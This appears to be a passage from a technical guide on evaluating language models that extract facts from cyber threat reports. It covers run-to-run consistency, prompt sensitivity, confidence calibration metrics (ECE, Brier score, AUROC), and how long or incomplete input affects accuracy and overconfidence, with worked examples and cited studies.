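Accuracy can also vary between runs. Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks, using settings meant to prevent any variation, and found differences in accuracy of up to 15%.

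Larger models look more consistent in some tests. Pinhanez and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.3, three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters answered 96% to 99% of the questions consistently, compared with 53% to 79% for the three small models. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones as agents. An agent takes many steps, and a change at any step can alter the outcome, whereas answering a multiple-choice question takes only one. Filling in a form from a report probably falls somewhere between the two.

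Figures for more recent models are scarce. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had several models score 18 counselling transcripts three times each. The ICC for a single run was 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are fairly high, but they are weak evidence about consistency in extraction, because a slight change matters much more in a CVE number than in a score.

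### Whether long reports make answers less stable

No published study appears to have measured how document length affects the flip rate of the facts a model extracts. The idea that long reports give less stable answers is a plausible inference, because long reports tend to mention more flaws and groups, which should produce more near-ties, and they often call for longer answers.

The serving program SGLang also cuts long inputs into chunks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. If two 6,000-token requests arrive together and a chunk holds 8,192 tokens, the first fits whole and the second gets cut partway through. The position of the cut depends on the length of another customer's request, and it can change the order of the additions.

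The closest thing to a measurement comes from the same source. LMSYS cut one long text at four lengths, put the resulting prompts into random batches and counted the different outputs over 50 trials. The model was Qwen3-8B, and the rows are three programs for one part of the calculation:

| Program | 1 token | 511 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,097 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 5 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
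| FlashAttention-3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Triton | 5 | 4 | 13 | 2 |

The number of outputs peaked at 2,048 tokens and was lowest at 4,097, so it did not rise steadily with length. But the test used a single text, and cutting it at a different point also changes what the model has to continue, which may leave one obvious next word or several. The result is a reason not to assume that length has an effect, but the test is too small to rule one out.

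The padding test can show whether a particular model's answers become less consistent as the input gets longer. The tester runs each padded passage five times at every length. Because the questions stay the same, any rise in the flip rate comes from the added text. With 130 questions at 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, this takes about 27 million input tokens.

### Rewording the prompt or reordering the document

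A model may answer differently when two analysts ask for the same facts in different words. This is prompt sensitivity, and a tester should report it separately from the flip rate because the input is no longer identical. The two are easy to confuse because every reworded request is also a new run. If a tester tries each wording only once, some of the changes would have happened even with the same wording.

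*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs varied at temperature zero with identical and slightly altered inputs. With identical inputs, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. With slightly altered inputs, the shares rose to 0.57 and 0.27. These figures count any difference in text, so they overstate how often the facts changed. But they show that a substantial part of the variation seen with reworded inputs can occur even when the input stays the same.

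The causes of changed answers are hard to separate when a test mixes different kinds of requests. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 items from contracts, with 12 requests per item across four conditions. With reasoning switched off and the temperature at zero, Qwen-3.5-4B scored between 73% and 80% in every condition but got only 17 of the 30 items right in all 12 requests. Again, many answers changed while the scores stayed stable, but the result isn't a flip rate because the requests weren't identical repeats.

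To separate the two, the tester can run the original prompt five times and each of several rewordings five times. Pairs of runs with the same wording give the flip rate, and pairs with different wordings give the combined effect. If answers differ in 4% of same-wording pairs and 11% of different-wording pairs, the wording accounts for roughly 7 points. The tester should check beforehand that the rewordings mean the same thing, because questions as similar as "Which flaws does the report mention?" and "Which flaws did the attackers use?" have different correct answers.

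The same design works for reordering a document, but threat reports are awkward to rearrange. A paragraph that begins "The group then exploited a second flaw" makes no sense before the paragraph describing the first. The tester should move only self-contained parts, such as a section on the group's earlier campaigns or a table of indicators. Most research on order is about the simpler case of reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, and its results can't be carried over to whole documents.

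Only the flip rate applies to a pipeline that uses the same prompt for every report. If analysts type their own questions, the combined figure is closer to what they will experience.

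## Obtaining a confidence figure and scoring its calibration

Repeated runs can also supply a confidence figure. If the same flaw appears in four out of five runs, the tester can take 0.8 as the model's confidence in that flaw. Two other common sources are the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and a number the model outputs when prompted for its confidence.

| Source | What the tester needs | Extra cost per report | Main weakness |
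|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A supplier that reveals them | None | Depend on the length of the answer, and are often close to 1 even for wrong answers |
| A number from the model | Ordinary access | A few tokens or one short request | Nearly always high |
| Agreement between runs | Ordinary access, with some randomness | One full run per sample | Misses errors that the model repeats |

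The three sources can give very different confidence figures for the same answer. A calibration score therefore applies to a particular model and source, and a test report has to name both.

### Token probabilities

The model already computes token probabilities when it generates text, but the supplier has to reveal them, and access varies by model. Mezzi and colleagues could get them only for GPT-4o. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, got them for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, but the service they used for Llama 4 Maverick did not return them. Neither study includes a GPT-6 or Claude model. A team that uses one should send a trial request to the exact model, at the reasoning setting it plans to use, before designing a test around token probabilities. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can always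 get them.

Most answers contain several tokens, so the tester has to combine their probabilities. Mezzi and colleagues multiplied them. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.98. A three-token group name then gets a confidence of 0.94, a ten-token CVE number gets 0.82, and a field that lists three such numbers gets 0.55. These differences come only from length. A rule that accepts anything above 0.9 would accept the name and reject the CVE numbers.

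The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly this string when it samples at temperature 1, not the probability that the answer is right. If the model is equally likely to write "Cobalt Strike" and "Cobalt Strike Beacon", neither can have a probability above 0.5, even if an analyst would accept both.

A common fix is the geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, which gives 0.98 for all three answers in the example. But it can hide a single low-probability token. Nine tokens at 1.00 and one at 0.50 have a geometric mean of 0.93, and in a CVE number that one token may determine which flaw is identified. For a field that needs an exact match, the lowest token probability is also worth recording.

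After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions, which tends to push its token probabilities towards 0 and 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but ECE rose by 0.13, and presenting the questions in the usual chat format added another 0.03 to ECE.

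*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in most of the model families it tested. Many of the trained models put nearly all the probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and had the same problem, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept their probabilities more spread out. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but could not test it.

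The probabilities may be of little use even when a supplier reveals them. Bouchard and colleagues had models write biographies and compared the geometric mean of the probabilities for each biography with the share of its facts that were correct. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 models. A tester should check how the confidences are spread before calculating any score. If nearly all of them are above 0.99, a cut-off will do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

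### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model for a confidence number works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the numbers hardly vary. Müller and colleagues found that models mostly chose from a few high values, and that the values from models trained to follow instructions were unrelated to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions. Qian's results on threat reports fit this pattern.

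The way a tester asks also affects the confidence figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely an answer was to be right, presenting the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of a user's message. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was 18 percentage points higher and ECE was 0.18 higher. Asking "How confident are you?" in the same conversation will therefore probably produce an inflated figure. It is better to start a new request and present the answer as somebody else's suggestion.

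Another method, P(True), asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. It needs an extra request and access to token probabilities. In ordinary chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 to 0.65 for P(True) and 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages, and P(True) was better calibrated for all six models. These figures are high partly because the models had to rate all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones. P(True) worked less well on long answers in tests by Müller and colleagues, where many models gave nearly every answer a value close to 1. Faults in the token probabilities can therefore carry over to P(True).

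### Agreement between sampled answers

To measure agreement, the tester runs the same request several times and takes the share of runs that give the same answer. The runs need some randomness, because at temperature zero nearly all of them would agree and nearly every answer would get a confidence close to 1.

The tester also has to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose four of ten runs name APT29, three name Cozy Bear and three name APT28. Comparing the text gives the most common answer a confidence of 0.4. Grouping the answers by meaning gives it 0.7, because APT29 and Cozy Bear are the same group. The matching rules used for scoring determine which group names and CVE numbers count as the same. For free-text descriptions, a language model can judge whether each of two answers implies the other, and count them as the same if so.

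Some methods use the spread over all the groups instead of the share of the largest. If $q_k$ is the share of runs in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy is zero when every run gives the same meaning, and 0.61 for the 7–3 split in the example. It can rank answers, but it isn't a probability, so the tester must convert it to one before scoring calibration.

Müller and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining a confidence figure, using 685,000 responses to science and maths questions. Only agreement between the final answers of ten runs gave confidence that matched accuracy well across models and subjects. The other three methods were P(True), stated confidence and a product of token scores. The models wrote out their reasoning, often over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the product of token scores shrank towards zero on long answers whether they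 were right or wrong. The final answers were options or numbers, much like the entries in an extraction form, but the questions were short, so the result is only indirect evidence about reading reports.

The main drawback is that ten runs of an average threat report take 40,000 to 50,000 input tokens instead of 4,000 to 5,000. Ten runs also give only a rough confidence figure for any single report. If the model would give an answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share of ten runs has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

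Agreement between runs is also misleading when the model repeats an error. If every run takes a flaw from the report's background section, that flaw gets a confidence of 1. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes how this can happen in a long answer. A model got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Further samples were very similar to one another and built on the same false information. When asked only about the profession in a separate session, the model gave inconsistent answers. Agreement on a whole answer can therefore be high because the later statements follow from an early mistake.

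### Calculating the scores

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark for right or wrong, the calculation is the same for all three sources. The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence. If group $m$ has $n_m$ answers, an average confidence of $\bar{c}_m$ and an accuracy of $a_m$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - \bar{c}_m \rvert$$

The Brier score needs no groups. If answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

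$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 0.95 contribute 0.05² each and the 15 wrong ones 0.95² each. The 30 right answers at 0.65 contribute 0.35² each and the 10 wrong ones 0.65² each. The total is 21.55, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.2155.

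Average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.75, so the model is overconfident by 0.08 overall. This gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in one group partly cancels overconfidence in the other. With all 100 answers in a single group, the ECE would also have been 0.08. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of groups. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten groups, each covering a tenth of the confidence range from 0 to 1.

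A reliability diagram shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, which the ECE does not. It plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 0.95 lies below the diagonal because the model is overconfident there, and the point for 0.65 lies above it because the model is underconfident. Both points are at the same height because the model is right 75% of the time at both levels. The diagram should show how many answers each point represents, since an accuracy based on five answers is unreliable.

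Confidence in this example doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A team that accepted only the answers at 0.95 would discard the other 40 and still be right 75% of the time. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Here the right answer has the higher confidence 24% of the time and ties 52% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.24 + 0.52/2, or 0.50.

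Now suppose that 57 of the 60 answers at 0.95 are right, and 18 of the 40 at 0.65. Accuracy is still 0.75 and the model is still overconfident by 0.08 on average, but the AUROC is 0.82. Accepting only the answers at 0.95 would now raise accuracy to 0.95.

If the model instead gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC only 0.50. Its Brier score would be 0.1875, better than the 0.2155 in the first example. In general, giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy $a$ produces a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. This is a useful baseline because confidence figures that score worse are less informative than the overall accuracy alone.

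AUROC can mislead too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A confidence figure based only on the difficulty of the question had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. On threat reports, such a figure would be high for easy reports and low for hard ones, but it would be the same for the right flaw and a background flaw from the same report. The tester can check for this by comparing the confidence given to right and wrong answers within each report. Xia and colleagues also tested ten real methods, which did not include agreement, on 11 models and found that most were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

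Small samples raise the ECE. If 105 answers were spread evenly over ten groups, each group would have about ten, and its accuracy would usually differ from its confidence by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.03 for 1,000 answers.

### The calibration scores for the threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues scored only GPT-4o. They report neither its average confidence nor a reliability diagram, either of which would have shown whether its confidence was too high or too low.

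For campaigns, without examples in the prompt, the ECE was 0.25 and GPT-4o got 72% right. If its confidence was about the same for every answer, it could have been near 0.97 or near 0.47, since both are 0.25 away from 0.72. The Brier score doesn't settle the matter. For a constant confidence $c$ it is

$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

which comes to 0.26 in both cases, and 0.26 is the published figure. A patching team would respond to the two cases in opposite ways. If confidence is too high, the team should accept fewer answers, and if it is too low, more.

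If the calibration run was as accurate as the main one, the ECE for attack group names is too high to come from overconfidence alone, as it is for campaigns after fine-tuning. Some of the confidences may have been too low because multiplying probabilities penalised longer names.

The study's one clear case of overconfidence is the ECE of 0.91 for flaws in the memory task after fine-tuning. Accuracy was zero, so the whole gap between confidence and accuracy must be overconfidence. But the model had no report to read in that task. Qian's tests are better evidence that models are overconfident when they extract facts, because they give both average confidence and accuracy.

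Some of the published scores also contradict each other. When every answer is wrong, the ECE is the average confidence and the Brier score is the average squared confidence. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the Brier score can't exceed the ECE. Yet for the flaws in the memory task, the Brier score was 0.98, which is higher than the ECE. For attack methods extracted from reports without examples, the ECE was 0.13 and the Brier score 0.46, but if the ECE was calculated with ten confidence groups of equal width, an ECE of 0.13 allows a Brier score of at most 0.40. Either some of the scores are wrong or Mezzi and colleagues calculated them in an unusual way. The finding of overconfidence in the memory task still holds, since both scores imply an average confidence above 0.9.

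Comparing the model's Brier scores with a baseline supports their distrust of its confidence better than the ECE does. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy would have produced a Brier score of 0.11 for groups and 0.20 for campaigns, while GPT-4o scored 0.15 and 0.26 (lower is better). If those scores are correct, a team that knew how often the model was right would have done better to ignore its confidence in individual answers, whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

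### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A single confidence figure is ambiguous when an answer can be partly right. In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that 80% could mean either an 80% chance that the whole answer is right or certainty that 80% of it is right. Splitting the answer into claims avoids the problem, because each claim is either right or wrong.

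A list of flaws is already split into separate items, so each flaw can get its own confidence. Suppose the first run lists flaws A, B and C. Of ten further runs, all ten list A, nine list B and three list C. The flaws get confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, and the team knows to check C. Treating the list as a single answer would give it a confidence of 0.3 at most, and A and B would look doubtful too. The further runs can also reveal flaws that the first run missed. If six of them list a flaw D, it gets a confidence of 0.6 and somebody can look for it in the report.

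Free text, such as an account of how the attackers got in, takes more work:

1. Have a language model split the answer into short claims, such as "the attackers sent emails with harmful links".
2. Run the original request several more times.
3. For each claim, have a model judge whether each of the new answers supports it. The share that do is the claim's confidence.
4. Mark each claim right or wrong against the reference answers, and calculate the ECE, Brier score and AUROC over all the claims.

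Bouchard and colleagues tested this method and several others on five models, which wrote biographies and short texts about science and geography. For each combination of model and dataset, the best method had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. Counting the sampled answers that support a claim was either the best method or within 0.01 of it in every combination. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.72, because a sentence often mixes right and wrong claims.

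Five extra samples were usually enough. With five samples and about 25 claims per answer, counting support takes six extra model outputs. A graph-based method, which scores a claim by its position in a network of claims and answers, performed about as well but takes 16. Turning every claim into a question and checking whether repeated answers agree takes about 176, and its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues explain that many questions about a small claim have several right answers. For example, if a group exploited three flaws, answers to "Which flaw did the group exploit?" could differ and all be right.

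Fan and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, with 50 people and 50 other topics. These are the average AUROCs over six models, or five for token probabilities:

| Method | Biographies | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (the best of three versions) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Share of sampled answers that support the claim | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Support combined with separate questions (IUQ) | 0.86 | 0.74 |

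IUQ, the paper's own method, asks the model up to three questions about each claim without showing it the original answer, and lowers the claim's score if the replies contradict what the model wrote before. This is meant to catch invented details that appear in every sample. IUQ gained only 2 or 3 points over counting support. It uses 47% more tokens than the graph-based method and was no better on GPT-4o's biographies.

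In both comparisons, GPT-4o had the lowest AUROC of any model on biographies, about 0.73, when confidence was measured by counting support. The errors a stronger model still makes may be ones it repeats, which would make agreement less useful as models improve, but two sets of biographies are not enough to establish this.

A confidence score with a high AUROC can still be a poor estimate of the probability that a claim is right. Bouchard and colleagues found that claim scores were moderately calibrated at best and rarely had an ECE below 0.1. The scores are therefore better for deciding which claims to check first than for estimating how many are right.

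Removing the lower-confidence half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 original claims, it also reduced the number of correct ones from 72 to about 45, a loss of more than a third. If the claims were vulnerabilities in a threat report, the patching team would lose real ones along with the false ones.

A model's confidence becomes less reliable as the parts of the answer being scored get smaller. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with only one correct long answer, so that software could mark every part without a judge. Confidence ranked whole lines by likely correctness fairly well, but often failed to pick out the wrong item within a line. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy but made the ranking worse. A team that switches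 to a reasoning model should therefore score the new model's confidence again, even if that model makes fewer mistakes.

In the two comparisons of claim methods, models wrote from memory without a document, so the figures may not carry over to extraction. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how poorly confidence can transfer between tasks. They chose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then checked what share the cut-offs caught on trivia questions. For Llama 3 8B, most of the 19 methods missed the target by less than 5 percentage points when the cut-off also came from trivia questions. When it came from maths problems, they missed by 7 to 30 points. Stated confidence missed by 17 points even when the cut-off came from trivia questions.

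## Whether long input makes a model more overconfident

A confidence cut-off chosen on short reports carries over to long ones only if the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy does. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on short reports, with an average confidence of 0.92, and 74% accurate on long ones. If its average confidence falls to 0.76 on the long reports, it is no more overconfident than before. If it falls only to 0.88, the model's overconfidence grows from 2 points to 14.

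Asking a model the same questions at several document lengths, and recording its confidence and accuracy at each, would directly test whether long input makes it more overconfident. No published study appears to have done this. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) write in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* that poor calibration persists with long context, but the four papers they cite appear to concern long answers, questions with several right answers, and training methods. In one of the four, Müller and colleagues used short questions and reported the length of the responses.

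Other studies vary a different kind of length:

- *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* tracks calibration as a model's own answer gets longer. With average token probability as the confidence, ECE rose from about 0.2 near the start of the answer to above 0.5 near the end. The later entries in a long list of flaws may therefore have less reliable confidence figures than the first ones.
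- *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) lengthens the prompt with solved examples. Accuracy generally rose, but the calibration error moved erratically and sometimes got worse.
- *GreekMMLU* (2026) found almost no correlation between the length of an exam question and the model's confidence. Exam questions are far shorter than reports, though, and a flat confidence is good news only if accuracy is flat too.

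### The same reasoning with and without filler

The best evidence that extra text can raise confidence comes from maths problems. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front. The table shows how accuracy (in per cent) and the length of the models' reasoning changed when they added the plays:

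| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths reasoning | Science accuracy | Science reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | −43% | 85.1 → 82.1 | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | −32% | 84.1 → 82.6 | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | −51% | 78.3 → 57.6 | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | −14% | 89.6 → 89.6 | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | −21% | 81.6 → 78.0 | −31% |

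The largest cut in reasoning reported in the abstract, 74%, was Gemini's on the science questions. That figure comes from a test without the plays, in which the model had already answered an unrelated question in the same chat. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 1 point, so shorter reasoning doesn't always mean worse answers.

Most of the reasoning the models left out would have come after they had found an answer. On an easier set of maths problems, MATH-500, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner with filler, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those new tokens in 21% of cases without filler and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler. Words that tend to introduce a second check, such as "wait" and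 "but", were less than half as common with the filler.

To measure confidence, they again deleted the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These are the shares of problems that got the top rating:

| Reasoning written | Rated without filler | Rated with 128 tokens of filler | Rated with 16,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
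| Without filler | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With filler | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Along each row, the reasoning is identical word for word. The solution can't have improved, so the filler itself must have raised the rating.

The increase is smaller than these percentages suggest. The model almost always chose one of the top two ratings, which stand for probabilities of 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. If each rating is counted as the midpoint of its range, average confidence in the first row rose only from about 0.91 to 0.94. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, which changes the average by less than a tenth of a point.

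The experiment shows that irrelevant text can change a model's confidence, but it doesn't show that the model became overconfident, because Rodionov and colleagues did not compare confidence with accuracy. The higher confidence may have been justified, since MATH-500 is easy for current models. Olmo 3, with only 7 billion parameters, solved 95% of it. If Qwen3-32B did as well, "almost certain" was the right rating for nearly every problem, and the filler brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

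### Attempts to restore the checking

Rodionov and colleagues tried three ways to make the models reason longer. In the first, they took reasoning that the models had written with filler in the input, added "Wait, let's check everything again" and let them continue. Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the filler kept and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the 72.7% it scored without any filler. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the filler kept and to 69.3% with it removed. With 400 problems, gains of a point or so could be chance.

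Next, they asked for maximum effort in the prompt. With filler, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma but fell by 2 for gpt-oss-120b. The prompt did little to stop filler from shortening the reasoning. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning was still 51% shorter with filler than without, the same as before.

They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on examples with irrelevant text added. After that, adding 32,000 tokens of filler barely changed the length of its reasoning but still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before fine-tuning, the filler had lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%, so the longer reasoning recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

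All of these problems could be solved without reading the filler. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas gave nearly the same results for the two models tested, but the model didn't have to search the lemmas for an answer either. A threat report is different because the long text contains the answer. Nobody has tested whether less checking does more harm there, but it plausibly could, since a second look might reveal that a CVE number belongs to another attack.

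### When part of the text is missing

Confidence can also stay too high when a model gets too little text. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer questions about single paragraphs. The model saw the whole paragraph, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10% or nothing, and answered each question ten times. Van Buuren measured confidence as the agreement between the ten answers.

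In a subset of 148 questions, accuracy fell to 0.05 when text was missing, while confidence fell only to 0.52. The rules for choosing the subset imply that both figures were 1.00 with the full paragraph, so accuracy fell by 95 points and confidence by 48, about half as much as it should have.

Some of that gap comes from the method. Van Buuren chose questions that the model could answer only with the paragraph, so accuracy was certain to fall sharply without it. Agreement also can't fall to zero, because even ten different answers give a confidence of 0.1. But the subset left out the worst cases. For 41 of the 400 questions in the full sample, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer without the paragraph. For example, it kept answering that "AFC" stands for the Asian football body, when the paragraph was about the American Football Conference.

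Entropy, which measures how spread out all ten answers are, tracked accuracy somewhat better than confidence did. With half the paragraph left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, while confidence explained 19%. Like confidence, though, entropy can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

These results matter for any system that shows a model only part of a report, such as retrieval software. If the search misses the sentence that links a flaw to the attack, the model may name a different flaw, and its confidence probably won't fall enough for users to notice the mistake.

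The passages that the search does find can make this worse. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions whose answers were not in the passages supplied. The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only 74% to 77% when search software had picked passages on the same topic. A search of a threat report will nearly always return text about attacks, so the lower figures are more relevant.

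Van Buuren proposes a check that needs no reference answers. If $H_0$ is the entropy of the answers without any text and $H$ is the entropy with the passages, then

$$\rho = \frac{H_0 - H}{H_0}$$

is the share of the uncertainty that the passages removed, counted as zero if they increased it. Full paragraphs removed about 80% on average. A value near zero is a warning that the passages may not contain the answer. It can also mean that the model already gave the same answer every time from memory, so the tester should look at $H_0$ as well.

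### Answering when the report has no answer

Sending the whole document avoids missing passages, but it can make models more willing to answer questions that the document doesn't settle. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that the patients' records did not state. The models declined to answer 88% to 99% of the time when they saw only the last visit, and 70% to 91% of the time when they saw the full record. For Claude Sonnet, the rate fell from 93% to 75%. The models declined least often when they saw no record at all, with rates from 0% to 69%.

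*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) reports a similar result. Four models handled 14.8% of unanswerable questions correctly when given a patient's full history, and 33.5% when a search by meaning picked out the relevant parts. Roig also found that fabrication generally rose with length. In all of these tests, the longer input also contained more material that resembled an answer, so length may not have been the cause. The tests also didn't record confidence, and a model can give an answer while rating it as doubtful.

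Evidence from long web searches suggests that models sometimes become less confident. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models gave up or gave uncertain wrong answers long before their context windows were full. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence that five open models stated at every step of a search. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. When the answer was right, last-step confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the search, and when the answer was wrong, it was 6 points lower.

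A model can therefore give a useful confidence figure after reading a great deal of text, but only once it has finished its search. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. AUROC measures only whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so all the figures could still have been too high.

### Whether long documents are simply harder

Long input may make models overconfident simply by making questions harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan they had published in advance. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and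 have long observed it in people.

One of the sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty but keeps the question the same. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is close enough. Official life tables give the true probability.

| Guess must be within | Average confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
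| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the true probability rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does because it is a noisy signal of accuracy.

Anything that makes a task harder, including a longer document, should then increase overconfidence. If confidence moves 46 points for every 82 points of accuracy, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 74% would lower confidence by about 9 points and increase overconfidence by 7. Van Buuren's results fit this pattern, with confidence falling about half as far as accuracy.

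The effect may be weaker in current models, most of which reason before answering. In LifeEval, the stated confidence of the five reasoning models correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Reading a text also doesn't always make a model overconfident. When tested on reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance test, every model but the smallest was underconfident.

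But difficulty doesn't explain everything. If filler only made problems harder, confidence should fall, though by less than accuracy. In the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, confidence rose. Misleading content could also have its own effect. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text could turn a model's right answers into wrong ones given with high certainty. Background mentions in a threat report could mislead a model in this way.

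### How to separate length from difficulty

A tester can find out by comparing short and long items that are equally hard for the model.

1. Prepare the padded passages at two lengths, such as 2,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each length, make versions with no distractors, one distractor and four, so that both lengths include easy and hard items.
2. Run every item ten times and record the answer and the confidence each time.
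3. Use the first five runs to group the items by accuracy. One group might hold all the items that the model got right three or four times out of five.
4. Within each group, use the other five runs to compare the accuracy and confidence of the short and long items.

The second set of runs is necessary because some hard items will enter a group by luck, and more of those will be long than short. The tester should confirm that the model is still about equally accurate on short and long items in the new runs.

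Suppose the model answers 70% of both the short and the long items correctly. If its average confidence is 0.80 on both, length causes overconfidence only by making the task harder. If its average confidence is 0.80 on the short items and 0.88 on the long ones, length adds 8 points of overconfidence beyond the effect of difficulty. With 100 items of each length and a standard deviation of 0.15 in confidence, the difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test would detect an 8-point effect.

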